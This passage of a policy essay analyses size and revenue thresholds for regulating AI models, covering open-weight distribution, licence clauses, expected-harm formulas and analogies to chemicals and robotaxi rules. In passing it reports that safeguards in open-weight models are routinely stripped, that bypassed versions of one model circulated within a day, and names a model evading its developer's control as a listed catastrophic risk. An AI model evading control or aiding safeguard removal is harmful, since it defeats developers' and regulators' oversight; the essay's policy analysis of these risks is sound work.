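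The level of the threshold matters as much as what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault admit that a low threshold would cover start-ups that still need nearly all their money for research, and they criticise a Colorado proposal set at $5 million. They mention as possible models a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold and a federal competition bill with a $550 billion cutoff. Either figure would spare start-ups, but OpenAI and Anthropic each earned only a small fraction of $100 billion a year when Appenzeller and Perault wrote, so a frontier AI law with that threshold would have exempted two of the leading developers. California's $500 million threshold protects small companies with far less loss of coverage.

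### A rich laboratory with no sales

The choice between a revenue test and a spending test matters most for a developer with plenty of money and no customers. A hypothetical example is a laboratory that sells nothing but has raised $4 billion from investors, spent $1.5 billion a year for two years, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger covers this laboratory fully, but a rule based only on revenue does not cover it at all. California and New York would treat it as a frontier developer but would not impose the duties of a large one, although New York's original test of compute spending would probably have covered it. The June federal draft would have left it out because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, even the basic definition of a frontier developer required more than $50 million in revenue. The July bill moved that requirement to the higher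 tiers, so the laboratory would have to report serious incidents but would not need a risk plan or an audit.

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is one such company. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. A revenue test can therefore protect a company as "little" even when it has raised billions of dollars.

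Lighter treatment of laboratories without customers has some justification, because they can't mislead millions of voters or bring down businesses that rely on them. But the FRONTIER Act concerns another kind of harm. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include help with making weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control, all of which are possible at a laboratory with no sales.

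The revenue test also does little to protect poor companies. A company must meet all three of the bill's tests to count as a large developer, so the revenue test changes the result only for companies that have already met the other two. Those companies have trained a model above 10^26 operations and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so they can afford an audit. The bill also doesn't define gross revenue. If the laboratory used its model to trade shares, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, lawyers could argue over whether its trading gains counted.

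Replacing "and" with "or" between the spending and revenue tests would cover the rich laboratory. It would also cover a start-up that had trained one large model cheaply and sold $50 million of services over three years, which the sponsors presumably want to exempt. A simpler change would be to drop the revenue test for large developers and keep the spending test. The start-up would still be exempt, and the laboratory would have to write a risk plan and pay for an audit.

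## Open-weight models and copies that cannot be counted

A revenue test misses a laboratory that sells nothing. It can also miss a developer that gives its model away, because other companies collect the money. Those companies also have the users. In Case C, about 300 hosts run the published model. The developer's own user count is zero, and would be even if the hosts served a hundred million people in total.

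### From release to private use

As an open-weight model spreads, fewer people can see who is using it and fewer can do anything about it.

| Stage | Who can count users | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, before the developer publishes the weights | The developer | The developer can change the model, cut off users or cancel the release |
| Download | Nobody (the download site counts requests for files) | The site can take down its page, but not the copies people have saved |
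| Hosting | Each host, for its own service | Each host can filter requests, suspend customers or drop the model |
| Modification | Nobody, until a host offers the new version | Whoever modified the model, and any site or host that carries the result |
| Private use | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

The preview stage can be very short. On 6 October 2026 the Paris company Mistral opened a preview of its Mistral Large 4 model, available only through an API. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights. It published them on 29 October. During those three weeks Mistral could have counted its users or switched the model off, but a trigger based on monthly users would not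 yet have had a full month of data.

Mistral also kept training the model during the preview, so early testers tried a different version from the one it released. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports the company's warning that the model might make it easier to attack other people's systems. Mistral plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. People who run the weights themselves will get those improvements only if they install a new version, and those who prefer the old behaviour can keep the old files.

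Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. Suppose a regulator acts when a model reaches five million monthly users, a year after its release. The regulator can still order hosts to filter or drop the model, which might remove most of its audience. That would be a good remedy for slanted political answers, but it would do little about a single user who already has a copy and wants to use it for an attack.

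For now, the size of the biggest models limits private use. Amazon released a coding model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Its smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type (KIberblick, *Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Most people will use models like these through a host. But a company can rent the chips and run the model itself, and then the cloud provider may know only that a customer has rented some machines.

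### Two billion downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed adoption figures, covering about 1,500 open language models. It combines historical data from Hugging Face, the main download site, with Lambert and Brand's own daily record of the site's public counters, and removes suspicious spikes from the older data. By March 2026 the models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. The report elsewhere gives a total of over 3 billion and does not reconcile the two figures, so it is safer to rely on the trend than on the exact level.

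Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. Ten machines that each fetch a small model once an hour to test software would produce 7,200 downloads in a 30-day month but no users. Lambert and Brand warn about this overcounting and about the opposite error, in which a host downloads a model once and serves it to many customers. The two errors do not reliably cancel out, because automated fetches mostly inflate the figures for small models.

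Cumulative downloads also never fall, even when a model's use does. Meta's Llama models had been downloaded 476 million times by March 2026. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts, Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. (OpenRouter supplied data only on each month's ten most used models, so zero means that no Llama model made the list.) Alibaba's Qwen family had by far the most downloads, at 942 million, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi processed the most text on OpenRouter in January 2026.

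Lambert and Brand reply that all the usage data they could find correlates strongly with downloads. That is a good defence of their own project, which compares countries and companies over time. But to apply a legal threshold, a regulator needs to know whether a particular model has six million users or four million, which a correlation can't show.

Modified versions make the count harder still. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports that the developers' official files for the Darwin models had about 33,000 downloads by April 2026, while one outside uploader's repackaged copies had about 45,700 and other repackaged copies had 17,900. The official pages therefore showed only about a third of the total. The paper takes the repackaging as a sign of active use, which is plausible, but someone may download a file and never open it.

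Other versions are derivatives, new models made by training an existing one further. Lambert and Brand identify them through a Hugging Face label that names the parent model, and by February 2026 about 69% of new derivatives in their data came from Qwen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. When someone modifies another person's version of Qwen, Alibaba has no direct way of knowing how many people use the result.

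Published research is another source of evidence. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Qwen in 22% of research papers that used a single family of models, and OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, in only 0.7%. Yet Lambert and Brand found that the larger version of GPT-OSS had exceptionally many downloads for its size. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025 and papers take time to write. Paper counts are better evidence of real use than download counts, but they cover only researchers.

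### Triggers in private licences

Some developers have written their own scale triggers into their licences. Each condition applies above the sum or number of users given below.

| Model | Who is covered | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Companies with 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release | Ask Meta for a licence |
| Kimi K2 | Products with 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" |
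| Kimi K3 | The same products | Display the name "Kimi K3" |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with $20 million in revenue over any 12 months | Make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI |
| Ergo | Hosts with $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Make a separate contract with Amazon |
| Mistral Large 4 | All hosts, whatever their size | Buy a licence for commercial use |

Meta's clause dates from Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) remarked that it fitted oddly with the company's praise of open source. It is also a strange measure of scale, because the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* tests a company's user count only once, on the release date. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so a company that had ten million users that March and has 900 million today needs no permission, while a company that was over the threshold then still needs it even if its audience has since collapsed. The count also includes users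 of all the company's products, whether or not they involve AI. In practice, the clause applies to a handful of companies that were already very large.

The clause in Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 is closer to a real deployment trigger, because it applies to products that use the model and takes effect whenever they grow large enough. Moonshot AI kept it for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and added the clause on hosts. A product has to display the model's name once its revenue exceeds $20 million in a month, whereas the clause on hosts applies once the total revenue of the host and its affiliates exceeds $20 million in a year. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold for hosts "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

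These clauses exist to protect sales. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free"), a September 2026 article on a Chinese technology site, describes open-source licences as becoming a way to charge for models. The clauses also have a useful side effect. A developer that must sign a contract with each large host will know who its large hosts are, and a regulator could ask for that list. The list would contain companies, not users, and would leave out small hosts and anyone who runs the model internally, which all three of the newest licences allow without a separate agreement.

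Licences also depend on people obeying them. Amazon's licence forbids anyone to deliberately bypass Ergo's safeguards, but KIberblick reported one day after the release that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face.

### The open-source exemption in the AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Requiring the summary makes sense because publishing the weights doesn't disclose the training data.

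A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. Mistral Large 4 probably falls into this group. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training, which gives

4,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations

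at full speed. The chips would have had to average less than about a fifth of that speed for the total to stay below the EU's threshold.

A developer can also lose the EU's exemption for open-source models by limiting the scale of use in its licence. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission wrote that a licence is not free and open source if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. On that reading, Llama 4, Kimi K3, Ergo and Mistral Large 4 do not qualify, however much compute went into them.

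The exemption works badly with a trigger based on reach. When a model loses the exemption because of its training compute, the developer knows before release. But the developer in Case C could publish an exempt model and learn that the Commission had designated it only after 300 hosts had adopted it. The developer would then have to reduce the risks of copies it can't change, and protect the weights from theft even though it had already published them. It could still usefully test the model, publish a safer version and warn the hosts, but no host would have to switch.

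A company that modifies the model will usually avoid a provider's obligations as well, because the same guidelines treat it as the new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute.

### What does a release add?

Open release has advantages. Outsiders can study the model directly instead of relying on the developer's account, and many do. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* found that open-weight models made up 59% of model choices in papers that used several model families. Customers also become less dependent on a few firms. Amazon (2026) says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt.

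If 69% of new derivatives come from Qwen, many projects depend on the design choices of one company, Alibaba, and may share its mistakes. But Alibaba can't take back the versions it has already published, so it has much less power over those projects than OpenAI has over a firm that rents GPT-6.

The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that users control the safeguards. Mistral reports that Large 4, as released, refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate the company measured for any open model. But people who set out to remove the safeguards trained into open models have generally succeeded, and any filter that a host adds is absent when someone runs the model elsewhere.

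*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, offers one way to weigh these effects, called the marginal-risk test. The result depends on how much a release adds to the danger from what people can already get, including ordinary tools such as search engines, and whether existing defences would cope with the addition. Showing that an open model can help with something harmful is therefore not enough to judge its release.

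Mistral Large 4 does fairly well on this test, at least for cyberattacks. It scored 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws, but on Mistral's own chart another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 57%. An attacker who wanted the strongest open model on that measure already had a better one. A release can also add speed or lower costs without adding ability. Ergo scored 38 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, below the open Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47, but by Amazon's measurements it finishes coding tasks 50% faster and costs about 10% less, which makes it practical to run more of them.

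For deliberate misuse, it is fairer to compare Ergo with other models that nobody can switch off than with a closed model such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 beat Ergo by 85 to 65 on Amazon's own coding test, which could be used to argue that Ergo adds no dangerous ability, but Anthropic can monitor Opus 5.5 and cut off a customer who misuses it.

The test has a more serious weakness when regulators apply it to successive releases. If each new model increases some danger by only 5%, each may pass easily, yet after ten of them the danger has grown by 63%. The first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability faces the strictest test, and everyone who copies it can truthfully say that the ability was already available. A regulator could limit this drift by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

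Either way, someone has to make the comparison before release, while the answer can still change the decision. They need to know what the model can do and what else is available, and knowing how many people will use it doesn't help much.

### Reports from hosts and download sites

Some dangers do depend on the scale of deployment, so someone still has to measure it. For open models, Röttger and colleagues' proposal to collect monthly reports from hosts works better than asking the developer. In Case C, it would replace the developer's meaningless figure of zero with the total reported by 300 hosts. It would also help when the developer is abroad. The EU may struggle to get data from a Chinese laboratory that has no European office, but it can ask a cloud company in Frankfurt how many people use that laboratory's model.

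Reports from hosts would work best for the largest models, which few people can run at home. But Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop. The reports would therefore be least complete for the kind of model people download most. This is less of a problem for a count in the millions, since one person with a laptop adds only one user. But a popular app that runs a small model on its customers' phones could add a great many users, and a law would have to make the app's maker report them even though it doesn't host the model.

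Download sites could fill some of the gaps. Hugging Face could report monthly requests for each model and which models are derived from which others. The regulator could use a sudden rise in downloads to decide which hosts to question, although the figures wouldn't show how many users those hosts had. When someone discovers a serious flaw in a model, the site could also warn at least the people who had logged in to download it.

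A download site could rarely report how much people actually use a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that people could use only 6% of them through the site's own systems without hosting the model themselves. Many of these models have hardly any users, so the share of use that goes through the site could be quite different. People can also download models from other sites, such as ModelScope, or pass the files on directly. A strict rule requiring proof of identity before download would probably send the people a regulator worries about to those other channels, while burdening the students and small firms who stayed.

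Labels for parent models would also need rules. Uploaders can leave them out, and some models, such as the Darwin models, have more than one parent because they were made by merging existing models. If a merged model has a million users, a regulator could add all of them to each parent's total and count everyone twice, or divide them between the parents and risk leaving both below the threshold. Adding all of them to each parent is better for estimating how many people a flaw in one parent might affect, because the merged model may have inherited the flaw.

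No version of these reports would show much about Case D if the firm had downloaded an open model. The reports count people, so if 40 employees supervised the firm's 100,000 instances, the firm would report at most 40 users, and the download site would record one download.

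## How expected harm changes with the number of users and copies

Whether an undercount matters depends on how harm changes with the number of users or copies. Some harms double when the number of users doubles, while others barely change. Harm from interactions between copies can grow much faster than the number of copies. The examples below use invented numbers.

### Small harms that add up

Suppose a chatbot has N users. Each has a chance p of acting on a harmful answer in a given year, and each such case does h euros of damage on average. The expected harm in a year is

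N × p × h

If one user in 1,000 follows bad tax advice each year and loses €200, the expected harm is 20 cents per user. That comes to €400 a year for the 2,000 users in Case A and €12 million for the 60 million in Case B. About 60,000 people in Case B would lose money each year. If the errors are independent, that number would rarely vary by more than 500, so an insurer could easily price the loss.

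Each user adds the same 20 cents of expected harm, from the first to the five-millionth, so there is no number of users at which the chatbot becomes dangerous. A threshold for this kind of harm has to be based on something else, usually the cost of regulating. The total harm would stay the same if Case B's users moved to smaller chatbots with the same error rate.

### The chance of at least one disaster

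For some harms, the first occurrence is the one that matters. If each user independently has a chance p of causing a disaster in a year, the chance that a particular user doesn't is 1 − p. The chance that none of N users does is that number multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in 10 million, the results are:

| Users | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | Expected number of disasters |
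|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 10 |

The chance of at least one disaster first rises almost in proportion to the number of users, then flattens out as it approaches 100%. If society could not recover from the first disaster, a threshold of 45 million users would be far too high. The chance would stay below 1% only if the service had fewer than about 100,000 users.

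Nobody knows p for a disaster that has never happened, and a record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If N users go a year without a disaster, p could still be as high as about 3/N, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no disasters that year. A year without a disaster among 10,000 users therefore can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the rate in the table.

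### Attackers who look for a way in

The disaster formula treats users as a random sample of the public. That assumption is reasonable for accidents and for people who misuse a chatbot on impulse, but badly misleading for people who will go to some trouble to get access.

Suppose 100 million people use a capable model with open sign-up, and ten of them (again one in 10 million) want to use it in an attack. If each has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Now suppose the developer cuts the service to 10,000 users but still lets anyone apply. If the remaining users were a random sample, the chance that they included an attacker would be only about 0.1%, so there would be almost no danger.

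But attackers can apply early, open several accounts or buy someone else's. If nine of the ten attackers still get in, the chance of a successful attack falls only from 40% to 37%, while almost 100 million harmless people lose access. The effect depends on how determined the attackers are. If half of them gave up, the chance would fall to 23%, which is still far above the random-sample result.

Vetting would reduce the chance much more. If the developer's checks let through only one attacker in ten, the chance would fall to 5%, whatever the number of users. A small user base helps indirectly, because a company can properly check 2,000 customers, as in Case A, but would struggle to check 100 million. Nobody can vet the people who run their own copies of an open-weight model, so the number of other users hardly matters.

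### When copies fail together

The expected loss from a million copies is the same whether they fail one at a time or all at once, but the loss in a given year can differ more from the average if they fail together.

Let σ be the standard deviation of one copy's yearly loss, a measure of how much it typically varies, and σ² the variance. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two copies, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances plus a contribution of 2ρσ² from every pair. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

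variance of total loss = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a million copies, even a correlation of 0.01 has a large effect. The part in brackets comes to about 10,000. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the total's standard deviation is about 100 times what it would be with independent copies.

If one million copies each lose €10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of €100, the expected total loss is €10 million whether or not the losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, the total will be within €200,000 of that in most years. If the correlation between any two copies' losses is 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is about €10 million, as large as the expected loss. This matters because hospitals that could work around 1,000 failures spread over a year might not cope with 1,000 in one afternoon.

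Independent losses also even out as a fleet grows, because the spread of the total rises only with the square root of the number of copies. Correlated losses stop evening out at around 1/ρ copies, which is 100 in this example. After that, doubling the number of copies nearly doubles the spread.

After one Zoox robotaxi struggled in heavy smoke, the company recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles on public roads, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Only one car had the incident, but all of them ran the same software. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, raise the same concern about essential institutions that depend on shared models or infrastructure, but add that this alone doesn't establish an existential risk.

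Sharing software also has an advantage, because one update can repair every copy. Splitting the million copies evenly between two models with unrelated faults would reduce the standard deviation by only 29%, and halving it would take four such models.

To measure the danger from a shared fault, regulators need to count all the copies that have it, wherever they run. The EU's Digital Services Act counts each service separately, so it doesn't measure this total.

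### Pairs of copies

Copies can also do harm by interacting, as when two trading agents keep setting off each other's sales. Each of N copies could interact with N − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

N(N − 1)/2

Ten copies form 45 pairs, 1,000 form 499,500, and the 100,000 instances in Case D form about 5 billion. If each pair had a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful interaction on any day, 1,000 copies would produce an incident about every five and a half years, while the instances in Case D would produce about five a day.

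That is an upper limit, because most pairs of copies never interact. If each instance in Case D exchanged messages with only 20 others, there would be a million links and an incident about every 1,000 days. When each copy has a fixed number of contacts, the number of links grows only in proportion to N. The operator's choice of which instances to connect can therefore matter more than how many it runs. Limiting messages isn't always enough, though, because instances that trade in the same market or edit the same code can affect each other without communicating directly.

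### When is a size threshold worth it?

A size threshold makes most sense when harm adds up user by user and compliance has a large fixed cost. Suppose a duty costs F euros a year regardless of the company's size, and removes a share r of the expected harm. Expected harm per user is ph, so the duty prevents N × p × h × r of harm in a year. It is worth its cost once

N > F/(phr)

If compliance costs €2 million, expected harm is €1 per user and the duty removes 10% of it, the break-even size is 2,000,000/(1 × 0.1), or 20 million users. It falls quickly as the harm per user rises:

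| Expected harm per user per year | Break-even number of users |
|---:|---:|
| €1 | 20 million |
| €10 | 2 million |
| €100 | 200,000 |
| €10,000 | 2,000 |
| €20 million | 1 |

The last row could describe a model that gives every user a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €200 billion in damage. The duty would then be worthwhile from the first user, and a size threshold would only delay the duty.

The formula can also give the harm per user at which an existing threshold would break even. At the same cost and effectiveness, that harm would be about 44 cents for the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, and €200 for China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users for companion chatbots. But China requires much less at its threshold, a repeat of the safety assessment. If that cost €50,000 and also removed 10% of the harm, the break-even harm would be €5 per user. The right threshold depends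 on the duty it triggers, so comparing thresholds across countries without comparing duties isn't very informative.

Cheap duties can start earlier than expensive ones. Suppose the expected harm is €1 per user and a €20,000 check removes 2% of it. The check breaks even at a million users. Moving from the check to the €2 million programme then costs another €1.98 million and removes another 8% of the harm, so the programme should start at about 25 million users instead of 20 million. The threshold is also higher for duties whose cost rises with the number of users. If the €2 million programme cost another 5 cents per user, it would break even on its own at 40 million users, and at 10 cents per user it would never break even.

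Uncertainty about the harm has the opposite effect. If the harm per user is equally likely to be €1 or €10, the average is €5.50 and the break-even size is about 3.6 million users. That is much closer to the break-even size for €10 (2 million) than to the one for €1 (20 million).

The calculation doesn't work for determined attackers, because the harm they do isn't proportional to the number of users. If attacks through a model cause €500 million of expected damage a year, a duty that prevents 10% of that damage saves €50 million whether the model has 10,000 users or 100 million. The formula also includes only average losses, so legislators who especially fear many failures at once should set the threshold below the one it produces.

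### Chemicals by the tonne

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, uses both kinds of rule. For most substances, a company's duties grow with the amount it makes or imports, but for some of the most dangerous ones the amount doesn't matter.

A company must register a substance once it makes or imports at least one tonne a year. GHS Pictograms, a compliance guide, explains that it must show that the substance can be used safely, and can't lawfully sell it in the EU without a valid registration. The data requirements then increase at three more thresholds:

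| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company must provide |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Basic data on the substance |
| 10 | More data on hazards, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 | The same, plus proposals for further tests |
| 1,000 | The same, plus proposals for the most extensive set of tests |

HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, says the requirements are cumulative. Tonnage plays the same role here as the number of users in the break-even formula. It is a rough proxy for how many people and how much of the environment a substance will reach, and a costly test is easier to justify when that exposure is large.

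REACH also reduces the fixed cost by letting companies that register the same substance share data and split the registration fee, according to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance's *What applies after 31.5.2018*. A company that reaches the next threshold must immediately inform the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA. The AI Act has no such duty for a model that passes 10,000 business users.

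However, because production is counted by company, ten firms could each make 900 kilograms of a substance, nine tonnes in total, without any of them having to register it. Röttger and colleagues' plan to add up a model's users across all hosts would avoid the equivalent problem for AI.

Even within the tonnage system, requirements depend on more than the amount. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority explains that some substances in the lowest band need only data on physical and chemical properties unless they meet certain hazard criteria. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) adds that companies must always submit all the relevant information they have, even if their band doesn't require it, so a small producer must include relevant results from tests it could have skipped.

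*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) lets ECHA require registration of a substance in finished goods, such as a dye in a sofa, if the goods contain more than a tonne of it a year in total and the agency has grounds to suspect that the substance escapes and poses a risk.

The first registration deadline, 30 November 2010, matches the break-even formula most closely. It applied to substances in general from 1,000 tonnes a year, to those very toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes, and to those that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm from one tonne. Assuming registration costs the same and is equally effective in each case, the formula would justify the gap between one tonne and 1,000 tonnes if a tonne of a carcinogen did 1,000 times as much harm as a tonne of an ordinary chemical. These thresholds determined only who had to register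 first, and smaller producers got more time.

The EU sets no minimum tonnage for substances of very high concern on its authorisation list. After a set date, a company needs permission to use even a few kilograms, with narrow exceptions such as laboratory research. This rule corresponds to the bottom row of the break-even table. It covers only known hazards, because someone must identify a substance as dangerous before it can go on the list, and a small producer may never have to run the test that would reveal the danger.

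It is harder to establish how well the tonnage bands work in practice. According to APA Engineering, an engineering firm, companies that move to a lower band after ECHA has sent them a draft decision on their registration must prove how much they made or imported in the previous year. This rule suggests that ECHA worries about companies understating their volumes to avoid expensive tests. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the bands direct testing to the substances that do the most harm.

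### A limit of 2,500 cars a year

American vehicle law uses size the other way round. It lets companies avoid some safety standards as long as they build few vehicles.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, can grant such exemptions on four grounds. Under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, three of them allow up to 2,500 vehicles a year for at most two years. One of these three requires the manufacturer to show that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. The fourth, economic hardship, allows up to three years, but OpenJurist's copy of the statute, *49 USC 30113*, limits it to manufacturers that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in the latest year.

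A separate programme lets small manufacturers build up to 325 replica cars a year without meeting the standards for whole vehicles, according to NHTSA. The exemption exists because compliance has a fixed cost. If that cost were $2 million a year (an invented figure), it would add about $6,150 to the price of each car for a manufacturer building 325, but only $20 for one building 100,000.

The limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles a year now matters for AI because robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals can't meet standards written for human drivers, so they need exemptions. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox can deploy up to 5,000 vehicles over the two years. It had 105 when it received permission, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

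Since NHTSA had already found the vehicle safe enough, the limit mostly protects the public in case that finding is wrong, by keeping total harm down while the company collects evidence. But 5,000 vehicles are too few to rule out a very rare fault. If all of them ran for a year without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as 6 per 10,000 vehicles a year. At that rate, a fleet of a million would have 600 disasters a year.

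NHTSA added conditions that address shared faults more directly. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes monthly reports on events such as lane departures, notice of major software releases, and NHTSA's power to order every vehicle to stop if there is an imminent safety risk. A stop order is especially useful when all the vehicles run the same software.

The limit has two serious weaknesses. It restricts how many vehicles a company adds each year rather than how many it operates, so a company that kept renewing its exemption could have 25,000 after ten years. It also depends on whether a vehicle has manual controls, which make little difference to the danger from faulty driving software. Transport Topics notes that Waymo hasn't needed the same exemptions because its current robotaxis keep their steering wheels and pedals. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare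 Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a bill in Washington, DC, would avoid this problem by limiting each operator to 200 autonomous vehicles.

NHTSA has also been slow to decide on applications. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March that the agency had spent years reviewing several of them without acting. Doubts about safety may explain some of the delay, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) says manufacturers have long seen the process as an obstacle.

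Congress has repeatedly considered raising the limit of 2,500 vehicles, but the limit has not changed. In 2017 a House committee voted 54–0 for 25,000 vehicles, rising to 100,000 a year (Carrier Management, 2017). Insurance Journal (2023) described rival proposals for 100,000 within four years and 80,000 over eight. A January 2026 proposal would have allowed 90,000 a year (Shepardson, 2026). Each proposal would eventually have raised the limit to at least 32 times its current level. Baker Donelson described the efforts in Congress as apparently stalled after the Zoox decision.

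The limit of 2,500 vehicles may soon matter less, because it applies only to vehicles that need an exemption. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the agency has updated its standards for vehicles without human drivers. NHTSA is also funding a three-year project to help create the first standards for how well automated vehicles drive. If the updates are finished first, companies could build any number of these vehicles before any federal standard covers how well they drive.

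## Harms that grow with the number of users

In early December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* ("ChatGPT passes 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying users"), which cites Bloomberg. At that size, a problem that affects one user in 10,000 each week affects 120,000 people. But any group of a billion people includes many who are ill, suicidal or badly informed for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so it is hard to work out how much harm the product adds.

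### Distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these shares into numbers of people using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column applies the same shares to the latest user count, though the true shares may have changed since October 2025.

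| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

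These figures estimate how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused it. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the research, cites a survey in which 5.2% of American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide over a one-year period. If ChatGPT's users resembled American adults, and everyone with such thoughts mentioned them to the chatbot in one or two weeks of the year, 0.1% to 0.2% of users would do so in a given week, even if ChatGPT never made anyone feel worse. Distressed people may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot, since it is free and always available.

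Detection errors matter a lot for signs this rare. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania were 0.02%, and the detection system wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, OpenAI would still measure about 0.07%. The system can also miss people whose messages show no sign of their illness.

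An experiment could come closer to measuring how much distress the chatbot causes. OpenAI already tests new versions on small groups of users, so it could compare how often signs of distress later appear in each group. That would show whether one version does more harm than another, though not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the medical notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. In 18 cases the chatbot seemed to amplify symptoms the patient already had, and in only three did it seem to set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having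 their first psychotic episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that such people are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

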